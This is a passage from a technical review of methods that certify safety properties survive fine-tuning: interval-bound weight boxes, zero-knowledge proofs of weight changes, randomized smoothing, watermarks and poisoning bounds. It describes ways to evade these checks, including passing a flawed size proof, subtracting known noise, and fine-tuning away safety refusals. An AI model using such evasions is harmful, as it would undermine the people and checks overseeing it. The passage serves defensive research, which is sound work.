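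$$\forall \theta \in T: \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\phi(\theta, x, y)\right] \le \delta.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution that examples come from, $\phi$ scores the model's failure on one example, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable average score. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $\delta = 0.1$ means an accuracy of at least 90%. The condition is statement (a) with an average score as the property. A domain containing only the checkpoint is valid if the checkpoint meets the limit, but it allows no updates, so the goal is to find the largest valid domain.

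Searching over sets of every shape is impossible, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider only boxes. They also estimate the average from a finite sample and use interval bounds in place of the true worst case. Using boxes and interval bounds can only make the region smaller. Estimating the average from a sample can make the result wrong, and needs a correction that comes later.

Even among boxes, the largest may not be the most useful. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 1 and capped at 2, and is safe whenever $w_1 + w_2 \ge 0$. The largest safe box lets each weight range from 0 to 2, for an area of 4. Another safe box lets $w_1$ range from −1 to 2 and $w_2$ from 1 to 2, for an area of 3. If a new task needs $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, only the smaller box contains those weights.

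The search adjusts the limits of the box, written $\alpha$, to raise the value of

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i)\right).$$

The first term is the size of the box. $\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the worst score that interval bound propagation allows for an example, and the number $\lambda$ acts as a price on exceeding $\delta$. Each round has two steps:

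$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda + \eta_d\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \phi_{\mathrm{IBP}} - \delta\right)\right\}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta_p \nabla_\alpha L(\alpha, \lambda),$$

where $\eta_d$ and $\eta_p$ are step sizes. If the box breaks the limit, the price rises until shrinking the box pays. If the box has room to spare, the price falls and the box grows. A further correction keeps $\theta_0$ inside. (The paper prints both steps with the opposite signs, which would undo the search. This is probably a slip of notation, since the experiments used a standard library for such problems.)

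The search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class instead of accuracy, because gradients require a score that changes smoothly and accuracy jumps whenever an answer flips. Its steps are also noisy, so the final box may slightly exceed the limit. For both reasons, the method ends with a separate check that recomputes interval bounds for the final box and counts the examples that are certain to stay correct. The proof depends only on this check, so a poor search can make the box small but can't make it unsound.

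The check is stricter than the definition requires. It counts an example as wrong if any setting in the box might misclassify it, even when no single setting misclassifies all the examples counted this way. Take a classifier that adds an adjustable number between −0.1 and 0.1 to a score and answers "yes" if the total is positive. One example should get "yes" and scores 0.05, while another should get "no" and scores −0.05. Some adjustments make the first answer wrong and others make the second wrong, but none makes both wrong. The worst accuracy for any single adjustment is therefore 50%, but the check returns 0%.

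### Why the new data and the training method do not matter

Once a box has passed, keeping an update inside it takes one line of arithmetic per weight:

$$\Pi_T(\theta)_i = \min\left\{\max\left\{\theta_i,\, \theta_i^L\right\},\, \theta_i^U\right\}.$$

A weight below its lower limit moves up to that limit, one above its upper limit moves down to that limit, and the rest keep their proposed values. The result is the point in the box closest to the proposed update.

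The proof covers every setting of the weights in the box, and the developer completes it before anyone chooses new data. The fine-tuner may then use poisoned examples, training from human feedback, a future optimiser, or manual edits to the weights. Whatever the method, the correction maps the resulting weights into the box, so statement (c) is true for the corrected procedure.

But the correction can undo what the update learned. Applying it once at the end may push many weights back together and leave the network worse at the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead apply it during training, so that later steps can make up for what earlier corrections removed. In low-rank adaptation, the correction acts on the full matrix $W_0 + BA$. After it moves some entries to their limits, the change generally no longer has low rank, so the fine-tuner has to store the whole matrix.

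The rule extends to a series of tasks. Each task gets its own box, and updates must stay where all the boxes overlap. For each weight, the overlap runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, where a model learns to choose actions by trial and error. It labels some actions in some states as unsafe, certifies a box of weights for the original task, and confines later learning to that box.

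A model can also have several alternative boxes. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds of the search, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the later rounds widened the intervals of weights with little effect on the output, while leaving almost no room to change the weights needed for the next task. They therefore save a box every few rounds and certify each one, so that fine-tuning can move to the box that is closest or gives the lowest loss on the new data.

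### InterContiNet, the forerunner

In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) had already trained networks inside boxes of weights. They studied continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another without access to the old data and tends to lose earlier skills. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, gives each task a box inside the previous task's box, so any accuracy that holds throughout the first box still holds after every later task.

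Training on each task has two phases. The first moves the centre of the box by ordinary training, with the centre of each interval written as

$$W_k = W_k^* + \tanh(\mu_k)\,\varepsilon_k^*,$$

where $W_k^*$ and $\varepsilon_k^*$ are the old centre and half-width. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the new centre cannot leave the old interval, whatever value training gives to $\mu_k$. The second phase starts with the widest intervals that fit inside the old box and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one example, a network reached 95.3% on its first task. A fraction of 95% would then guarantee about 90.5% through all later training.

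The guarantees were often far below actual performance. With the fraction set at 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. The stopping rule also relies on running averages over recent batches, so a firm guarantee requires a full pass over the data once the box is final.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared InterContiNet with methods that only discourage forgetting, using MNIST with the ten digits split into five tasks. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units. They measured accuracy at the end of training, averaged over all five tasks.

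| What the network must do | Ordinary training | Best rival method | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two digits apart, knowing which task they belong to | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Answer the same two-way question for every task | 64.6% | 84.4% | 77.8% |
| Name the digit, out of all ten | 19.0% | 49.4% | 40.7% |

So the hard limits reduced accuracy somewhat in the two harder settings. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. When the network was given the task's identity, InterContiNet reached 72.6%, while a method that trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs reached 93.0%.

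InterContiNet cannot handle batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using running averages of past data, because nobody can bound those averages in advance. It also shrinks a box of weights until the box passes, rather than searching for the largest box that would pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found it prone to collapse and noted that its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$. On two MNIST tasks, their own method found the box in 13 seconds, while InterContiNet took 52.

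### From a sample to every future example

The definition of a locally invariant domain concerns an average over all examples that might ever come up. The check uses only $N$ of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bridge the gap with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For scores between 0 and 1, the true average is at most

$$\hat{\phi}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

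with probability at least $1 - \beta$, where $\hat{\phi}_N$ is the sample average. With 1,000 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, the added term is $\sqrt{2.996/2000} \approx 0.039$. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the box may therefore lose at most 61 of the 1,000 examples. Chebyshev's inequality, which they offer as an alternative, would add up to 0.071.

They write the inequality for the error of one updated model, but a fine-tuner who had seen the sample could choose an update that does well on it and badly elsewhere. The interval check can avoid this problem if each example is scored 1 when the check counts it as lost and 0 otherwise. For a fixed box, each example has one score, so a single use of Hoeffding's inequality limits the share of future examples that the check would count as lost. No model in the box can have an error rate above that share, however the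 fine-tuner chose it.

This argument works only if the box is fixed before the sample is drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data in their theory, but their printed algorithm trains the first model on a dataset $D_1$ and then uses the same $D_1$ to find and certify the box.

Suppose a word-counting classifier has one weight per word, and 20% of future texts contain some word that appears nowhere in the sample. The search can widen the intervals for those words' weights without limit, because they affect no sample text. The check might then show that every setting in the box gets at least 95% of the sample right, even though some settings could get all of that 20% wrong. Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 percentage points would not cover the difference. With 1,000 fresh texts, the check would fail on about 200 of them, which would reveal the problem.

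If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, their certificates are valid proofs about the examples in $D_1$ but give no formal guarantee for new ones. InterContiNet has the same limitation, which Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy to fix by searching on one part of the data and running the final check on another.

Saving several boxes requires another adjustment, because each one adds another chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The language-model experiments ran 700 rounds and saved a box every 20 rounds, for a total of 35 boxes. Dividing $\beta$ by 35 makes all the guarantees hold simultaneously, but raises the added term for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 5.7 points.

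Those experiments also used balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, which depends heavily on the rarer class. If only 100 of the 1,000 examples were hateful, the added term for a single box would be about 6.5 points.

### How much learning the boxes allowed

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST split into five pairs of digits, each with one odd and one even, over 100 random splits. The network had two convolutional layers, with about 1,800 weights between them, and one ordinary layer. All of its weights could vary.

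When the network was given the pair of digits each image came from, every method learned the new pairs without losing accuracy on the old ones. In the harder settings, average accuracy fell for every method as tasks accumulated. The safe-region method had competitive average accuracy and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. It retained higher accuracy on the first pair than the other methods when the network had to sort odd digits from even.

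Part of this success came from how they trained the first model. A network trained on only two digits tends to classify any image as one of them, and its weights may have to move a long way before it can predict another digit. They added a penalty for confident predictions on random noise, which shortens that distance. A developer with a finished model would have to retrain it to use this penalty.

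Performance rose when the method could store up to 15,000 old examples. In this version, if the network has not reached a target accuracy on the new task, the algorithm draws 200 stored examples per task and computes a new box around the current weights. This loses much of the method's original appeal, because it requires keeping the old data and certifying again. The sample is also small enough that the Hoeffding term at 95% confidence is 8.7 points for a single task.

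A two-task test shows how much the choice of box matters. The network learned one pair of digits and then another, and had to name each digit without being told which pair it came from. With a box found in the ordinary way, accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. Guessing between the two new digits would have scored 0.50, so the box had prevented most of the learning on the second pair.

Freezing some of the weights helped. Each weight that may vary uses up some of the tolerance $\delta$ allows, so fixing one leaves more room for the others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried freezing the weights that mattered most to the old task. They also tried freezing those that mattered least to the next task, using a little of its data to identify them. The table gives average accuracy on the second pair over 15 runs, with one of their two measures of importance.

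| Share of weights frozen | Chosen with old data only | Chosen with data from the next task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.39 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 82.5% | not tested | 0.73 |
| 95% | not tested | 0.07 |

The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 around the best figure. Using data from the next task does not weaken the guarantee for the old one, since the box has to pass the same check, but such data must be available. A company that adapts its own model to a known purpose will have some, while a developer who releases a model to the public cannot anticipate every use.

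For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and kept all but its final part fixed after the first task. The main text and an appendix differ on the other details. The main text describes five random pairs of classes and a single linear layer as the final part, while the appendix describes hand-picked pairs, such as cat and truck, and a small network in place of the linear layer. Accuracy was again comparable to that of rival methods. It was higher when the task was to distinguish animals from vehicles, although the guaranteed minimum was below the accuracy the rivals achieved.

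In their experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the models only to turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They trained a single linear layer on the embeddings to recognise hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then found boxes for that layer and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. The embeddings came from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba. A second experiment started with an English sentiment classifier and updated it on other languages.

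In both, the guarantees on the original task were well above trivial, and accuracy on the new task was often close to the baseline or better. However, the hate-speech baseline was always M2-BERT, even when the certified layer used another model's embeddings. When a certified layer on OpenAI's embeddings beats this baseline, the reason may be the better embeddings.

All of these tests kept the language models' weights fixed and varied only a single linear layer on top. This is the easiest case for interval bounds, which are exact for each example when a linear layer's inputs are fixed. Fine-tuning the language model itself would change those inputs, and the certificate would no longer apply.

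Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle handle models of any size, since the correction works on any list of weights. But interval bounds loosen with depth, so they expect the search to give the first layers the narrowest intervals. In a deep enough network, they write, the early layers may be effectively frozen while the last ones can still change somewhat. *SafeAdapt* says the same looseness limits the size of its regions. For a language model with dozens of layers, the guarantee would probably allow changes only near the output.

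### Projections that do reach inside language models

Other methods project updates to the inner weights of language models, but onto regions that nobody has proved safe. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its safety training and treats the difference as a "safety subspace". If a low-rank update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA uses the projection instead. AsFT applies a similar constraint to the gradient at every training step.

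*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its subspace from a model's internal values on harmful prompts. For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the method records $x$ on a set of these prompts and finds the directions in which $x$ hardly varies. It then replaces an update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,\Pi$, where $\Pi$ keeps only those directions. On the recorded prompts, $\Delta W\,\Pi x$ is close to zero, so the layer's output should barely change.

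The projection does not give a certificate, because it allows updates along directions where the recorded values are small but not zero, and it does not limit the strength of those updates. If the recorded values have a size of 0.001 along some direction, an update of strength 1 along it changes the output by 0.001, but one of strength 1,000 changes it by 1.

An exact version would certify that updates of any size leave the network's output unchanged on the recorded prompts. If the recorded values were exactly zero along every direction that $\Pi$ keeps, and only the projected matrices changed, the first changed layer would give the same output as before on each recorded prompt. The next layer would then receive the same input, and so on to the end. The guarantee would not loosen with depth, but it would not cover the same request in different words. A layer with 10,000 incoming values is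 certain to have directions along which all the recorded values are zero only if the record has fewer than 10,000 positions (one per word or piece of a word).

### Who applies the correction

A developer who had a certified box for a large model could keep the weights inside it on its own servers by correcting every update. When somebody else does the fine-tuning, the developer or a regulator may want evidence that the new weights are in the box. If both checkpoints are public, anyone can check by subtracting one from the other. Checking is harder if the fine-tuner wants to keep the new weights secret, but zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else, make it possible in principle.

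One option is to prove how the model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a released model was produced from a public starting point by a declared training program and a committed dataset. If the declared program includes the correction, a valid proof implies that the model lies in the box.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proves a property of the difference between the original and fine-tuned checkpoints, without examining the training. The developer publishes a commitment to the original weights, which is a short string that fixes their values without revealing them. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that the change $\Delta$ has a permitted form. The paper calls this a succinct model difference proof and gives one for each of three kinds of change.

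#### Low-rank changes

To show that $\Delta$ has rank at most $r$, the fine-tuner treats its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables, $P_\Delta(X, Y) = \sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij} X^i Y^j$. The rank is at most $r$ exactly when this polynomial splits into $r$ products of one-variable polynomials:

$$P_\Delta(X,Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(X)\,g_k(Y).$$

The fine-tuner first commits to every $f_k$ and $g_k$. The verifier then picks a random point and checks that both sides agree there. If the rank is too high, the two sides are different polynomials, which agree at very few points. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, using arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, a false claim passes with probability below $2^{-243}$.

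The condition must hold exactly. If a fine-tuner adds a low-rank update to the original weights and rounds the result, the total change usually has full rank, so the weights must be stored with enough digits to avoid rounding.

#### Sparse changes

Here the fine-tuner claims that at most $k$ weights have changed, and commits to which weights these are and how much each has changed. For both the old model and the new one, the verifier multiplies every weight by a random number and adds up the results. The two totals must differ by exactly the amount the declared changes would produce. An undeclared change passes with probability $1/q$, where $q$ is the size of the number system, and repeating the check lowers this probability. The weights stay hidden because the arithmetic is done on committed values.

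#### Changes of bounded size

The third proof is meant to show that the straight-line distance $\|\Delta\|_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it has a flaw. The verifier draws $m$ lists of random signs, with one sign for each weight. For each list, the fine-tuner adds up all the changes with those signs and proves that the total is no bigger than a threshold $\tau$. With $p$ as the permitted chance of error, Shang and colleagues set

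$$m = \left\lceil 4\varepsilon^{-2} \ln(1/p) \right\rceil, \qquad \tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(2m/p)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, this gives 19 lists and a threshold of 4.06. Their theorem implies that a change longer than about 1.34 will fail with probability at least 99%. But if a fine-tuner moves a single weight by 4, every signed total is 4 or −4, and the change always passes. Changes spread over many weights also mostly pass, and one just longer than 1.34 fails only about 4% of the time. The error is that the argument uses a known upper limit on the chance of a large total as a lower limit.

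It looks repairable by limiting the average of the squared totals, which estimates $\|\Delta\|_2^2$. With enough lists, this limit would catch such changes. In the example above, each squared total is 16, above the permitted 1.

#### Costs

An earlier version of the paper gives costs for a language model with 7 billion weights.

| Proof | Size per block of weights | Time to verify a block |
|---|---|---|
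| Bounded size | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
| Rank at most 8 | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| At most 100 changed weights | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |

For the whole model, that version reports a combined proof of 3.8 MB, which takes 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end graphics processor and 0.3 seconds to verify. The revised version instead evaluates a prototype on synthetic data and on GPT-2, a much smaller language model, with simulated polynomial commitments. The storage and time needed at 7 billion weights are therefore uncertain, and the repaired size proof might need more of both.

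### Membership of a region is not safety

Shang and colleagues state that their proofs constrain the weights, not the model's behaviour. Turning such a proof into a safety guarantee would require certifying the permitted region, but their three kinds of region fit badly with the boxes that interval methods certify.

Limits on the number of changed weights or on the rank of the change allow changes of any size. Shang and colleagues let a policy combine these limits with a limit on size, which makes the region at least bounded.

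A limit on distance from the checkpoint defines a ball, which has to fit inside the certified box. If a block has a million weights and each may move by 0.01 in either direction, the largest ball that fits has a radius of 0.01, while the corners of the box are at a distance of 10. One frozen weight reduces the radius to zero, unless the policy treats that weight separately. The search is expected to leave early layers almost frozen, so this would come up often. A proof that each weight lies in its own interval would match the box exactly, but it is not one of the three proofs.

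In the earlier version, Shang and colleagues suggest setting the limits by running the intended fine-tuning several times and allowing two or three times the distance the weights move. This is a reasonable way to spot unusual updates, but the limits aren't based on how far the weights can move before a safety property fails, which may be less than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

They also describe chains of proofs, in which each version of a model is compared with the one before. For a certified region, each version must instead be compared with the original checkpoint, because ten permitted steps of length $\varepsilon$ can move the weights by $10\varepsilon$.

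A proof about committed weights also does not show that a service runs those weights, which requires a separate proof for its outputs. The whole approach depends on the fine-tuner having a reason to take part. A platform can refuse to host a model without a proof, and a regulator can require one before a hospital uses the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest writing the certified region into a model's terms of use, but those terms would not stop someone who has downloaded the weights and runs them privately.

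## Guarantees obtained by averaging over random changes to the weights

Interval bounds loosen with depth because they are computed layer by layer. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise, evaluates the result many times, and derives its guarantee from the average alone, without analyzing the network's internal computation. Researchers first added the noise to input images, and others have since applied the method to training labels and weights.

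Let $h(\theta)$ be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a list of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The smoothed score $g$ is the average of $h$ over copies of the model in which every weight has received independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[h(\theta + \varepsilon)\right].$$

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, use a known theorem to limit how far this average can fall. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\delta$, then

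$$g(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(\theta)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

### Why the average cannot fall quickly

The noisy copies are distributed around $\theta$, and fine-tuning shifts the center of this distribution by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so copies that scored well before still make up most of the average.

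The exact formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of good and bad weight settings. In that arrangement, the bad settings lie where the density of the noisy weights after the change $\delta$ is highest relative to the density before it. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, so the bad settings fill the region beyond a hyperplane perpendicular to $\delta$. If 99% of the noisy copies of the original weights $\theta$ are good, the hyperplane is $2.33\sigma$ from $\theta$. Moving the weights by $\sigma$ towards it reduces the distance to $1.33\sigma$, and 91% of the copies are still good in this worst case.

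| Average before the move | After a move of $\sigma$ | After $2\sigma$ | After $3\sigma$ | Move at which the bound reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 | $1.28\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.76 | $3.72\sigma$ |

Nobody can compute $g$ exactly for a large network, but sampling gives a lower limit. Each trial draws a fresh noisy copy and one random question from the list, then records a pass or a fail. Chen and colleagues compute the limit from these counts with the Clopper–Pearson formula, set so that the limit is wrong at most 1% of the time. If all of 10,000 trials pass, the formula gives $g \ge 0.9995$, and the bound stays above 0.5 for moves of up to $3.3\sigma$. A million trials without a failure would only extend that to $4.4\sigma$, so getting a much larger radius requires raising $\sigma$.

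### What billions of weights do to the radius

Neither the depth of the network nor the number of weights appears in the bound, which is an advantage over interval methods. The number of weights still matters, though, because the noise grows with it. Gaussian noise on $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about $84{,}000\sigma$ for 7 billion weights. The model has to keep working after a random change of that length for the guarantee to cover deliberate changes of two or three $\sigma$. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to any direction an attacker might pick, and the part along that direction is typically no longer than $\sigma$.

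The amount of noise a model tolerates therefore determines the radius. Chen and colleagues put the tolerable level for Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B at $\sigma = 0.003$, which gives the noise a length of about 251. Even if the average score under that noise were 0.99, the guaranteed score would fall to 0.91 for a weight change of length 0.003 and to 0.25 for one of length 0.009.

A weight change of length 0.003 is tiny for a model with 7 billion weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit storage format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so moving 600 such weights by one step each produces a change of that length.

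The bound is even less useful if the permitted changes form a box (a limit on $\ell_\infty$ distance). A box that fits inside a ball of radius 0.003 lets each of 7 billion weights move by less than 0.00000004. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* that Gaussian smoothing gives no meaningful certificates for distances of this kind in high dimensions. They use mollifier smoothing, another form of averaging, and report certificates for every $\ell_p$ distance from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$. Their aim was to protect watermarks, the application in which smoothing over weights first succeeded.

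### Certified watermarks

To detect theft, a company can watermark its model by training it to give preset wrong answers to a secret set of images, called a trigger set. A suspect model that gives the same wrong answers is probably a copy. Thieves can often erase the watermark by fine-tuning the model, so Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, looked for a watermark that provably survives any small enough change to the weights.

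The ownership check adds noise to many copies of the suspect network, measures each copy's accuracy on the trigger set and takes the median. The theorem applies to the share of copies that score above any given level. With $\sigma = 1$, if 84% of the original network's noisy copies classify at least half the trigger set correctly, then at least 50% still will after any weight change of length 1, so the median accuracy stays at or above one half.

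An ordinary network would not tolerate noise this strong, so after five epochs (passes over the data) of normal training, they began adding noise to the weights whenever the network trained on trigger images. They used 20 noise levels up to $\sigma = 1$ and averaged the gradient over 100 draws at each level. The network was ResNet18, the image classifier also used in the weight-perturbation and safe-region experiments. On CIFAR-10, the noise training lowered its ordinary test accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

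With text superimposed on the trigger images, the certified trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% for weight changes of up to 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1 and 5% at 1.2. The certified radii were smaller on MNIST, where the accuracy was 95% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.8. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 increased the certified trigger accuracy at distance 1 from 51% to 98%, but reduced test accuracy by about two more points. Training failed with the same settings at $\sigma = 1.5$.

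Fine-tuning moves the weights outside these regions almost immediately. The first epoch moved the CIFAR-10 weights by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker escapes the certified radius within 0.03 to 0.3 epochs. They argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless because a direct attack that moves the weights that far cuts test accuracy to 8.4%, which is worse than guessing. This holds for the worst direction, but a thief would use a fine-tuned network, which still works after its weights have moved much farther.

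The watermark often survived well beyond its certificate, provided that the owner measured it with noise. These are trigger accuracies after 50 epochs of attack:

| Dataset and attack | Single network, no noise | Median of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning at rate 0.0001 | 9.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning at rate 0.001 | 10.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, training on the original network's answers | 81.3% | 100% |
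| The same, with a penalty on the weights and rate 0.1 | 27% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at rate 0.0001 | 23.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at rate 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the attack removed the watermark from the network itself but had almost no effect on the noisy copies around it. Fine-tuning without noise probably changed the answers only in a small region of weight space. The opposite can also happen. In another test, a fine-tuning attack reduced the noisy copies' median trigger accuracy to zero in 32 seconds, while the network itself still got every trigger right.

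This gap matters little for an ownership check, because the owner does the measuring and can add noise to the suspect's weights if a court or a cooperative platform hands them over. The gap is more serious for a safety guarantee, which has to cover the network people run.

### The basin bound for language models

Chen and colleagues applied the theorem to language models after studying how such models respond to random weight changes. They tested three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight model from Mistral, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, using the harmful requests in AdvBench for the safety test. As the weights moved in a random direction, each score stayed nearly flat up to some distance, a region they call a basin, and then collapsed. Larger models had wider basins. The basin of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model was nearly twice the size of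 the basin of the 7-billion-weight one.

When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. The plots are too coarse to show how close the certified radius is to the true one. Even one-sixtieth of the range plotted for Llama is a distance of about 9, which is thousands of times the radius the theorem can certify at the noise level they used for Qwen.

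For Qwen2.5-7B at $\sigma = 0.003$, the paper's sampling gave an average safety score of at least 0.9. The theorem then guarantees a score of at least 0.61 after the weights move a distance of 0.003, and the guarantee drops below 0.5 at about 0.0038. But the paper lists 0.1, or $33\sigma$, as the radius of the guaranteed region. Keeping the bound above 0.5 at that distance would require fewer than one noisy copy in $10^{240}$ to fail, which no amount of sampling could establish. Even at 0.01, a tenth of the listed radius, the bound is only about 0.02.

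Fine-tuning moved the weights much farther than the distance at which the guarantee drops below 0.5. Ten steps of training on AdvBench to make the model comply with harmful requests moved them by 27, about 7,000 times that distance. One epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, moved them by 38 or 101, depending on the learning rate. Alibaba's long-context version of the model is 152 away.

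Chen and colleagues compare these distances with the basin's size of 251 and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although one of their examples, a reasoning model made from Qwen's mathematics model, lies 359 from its starting point, which is outside it. But 251 is the basin's size in random directions, and fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. At a distance of 27, the model from the AdvBench run had lost its abilities and answered only with phrases like "Sure, here is". By contrast, safety held up about as well along the direction of the long-context version as in a random direction. The conference version, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026), describes adversarial fine-tuning as moving in nearly the worst direction.

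Widening the basin would raise the radius in proportion. To do this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights, adding noise at every training step much as in the watermark work. They say that basins can easily grow fivefold. The fine-tuned model could hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original produce gibberish, but it performed like a model trained only on the fine-tuning data, with no pre-training. They suggest adding the noise throughout pre-training, but lacked the computing resources to try it.

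A fivefold gain would still be far too small. With a starting average of 0.99, keeping the bound at 0.5 after a move of 27 would require a $\sigma$ of about 11.6, nearly 4,000 times the level that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates. Typical weights in such models are a few hundredths or smaller, so noise of that size would overwhelm them.

Restricting which weights can change looks more promising. If fine-tuning may alter only a million weights, the noise needs to cover only those, and its length is $1{,}000\sigma$ instead of $84{,}000\sigma$. If the model could tolerate noise of the same total length in these weights alone, $\sigma$ could rise to 0.25 and the radius would grow 84-fold. That is a large assumption, and the basin experiments do not test it because they add noise to all the weights.

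### What would have to be deployed

Even a large radius would certify only the average over noisy copies of the model. Suppose a model has one weight and behaves badly only when that weight is between 0.499 and 0.501. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noisy weight falls in that range less than 0.2% of the time, so $g$ is above 0.998 whatever the weight's starting value. If someone fine-tunes the weight to 0.5, the model always behaves badly when run without noise, so the certificate, though correct, is useless to anyone running it that way.

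The theorem applies only if the deployed system itself contains the noise. A service could draw a new noisy copy for every request, which makes its expected score on the listed requests exactly $g$. It could also run many noisy copies on each request and act on the majority, but this multiplies the compute needed for every answer. A fixed pool of 100 copies would take less compute to run, but a 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would need 1.4 terabytes of storage. By Hoeffding's inequality, the pool's average score would be at most 0.12 below $g$ with 95% confidence.

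Chen and colleagues propose drawing the noise once and deploying the resulting network. They bound how far its score can fall below the average by $L\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$, where $p$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the weights change. But they also write that the gradient of a neural network cannot be bounded, and a score that counts correct answers has no finite $L$ because it jumps whenever an answer switches between right and wrong.

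A weaker guarantee does not require $L$. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at least 0.91, at most 18% of copies can score 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.91. A single random copy therefore scores above 0.5 with probability at least 82%, which still allows an 18% chance of failure.

In all of these arrangements, someone other than the fine-tuner has to add the noise, and only after fine-tuning ends. A fine-tuner who knows the noise in advance can subtract it, or choose an update that works badly with that particular draw. The host must also reject or shrink any update longer than the certified radius. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) covers the case of a user who fine-tunes a pre-trained model that may contain a backdoor. This user wants the noise because it protects their own predictions, whereas someone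 who downloads a model to strip out its safety training has no reason to add it.

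## Bounding every model that training could produce from altered data

Interval bounds and smoothing both start from a given region of weights and do not ensure that training stays inside it. Abstract Gradient Training computes the region from the training run. At each step, it maintains a box containing every checkpoint the run could have reached if its data had changed by up to a stated amount. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for poisoning attacks in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) combined poisoning, deleted data and privacy in a single framework.

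### What may change and what stays fixed

The method covers three kinds of change to a dataset. An attacker may alter up to $k$ examples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Up to $k$ examples may be removed, as when people ask a company to delete their data. An attacker may also replace up to $k$ examples with arbitrary ones.

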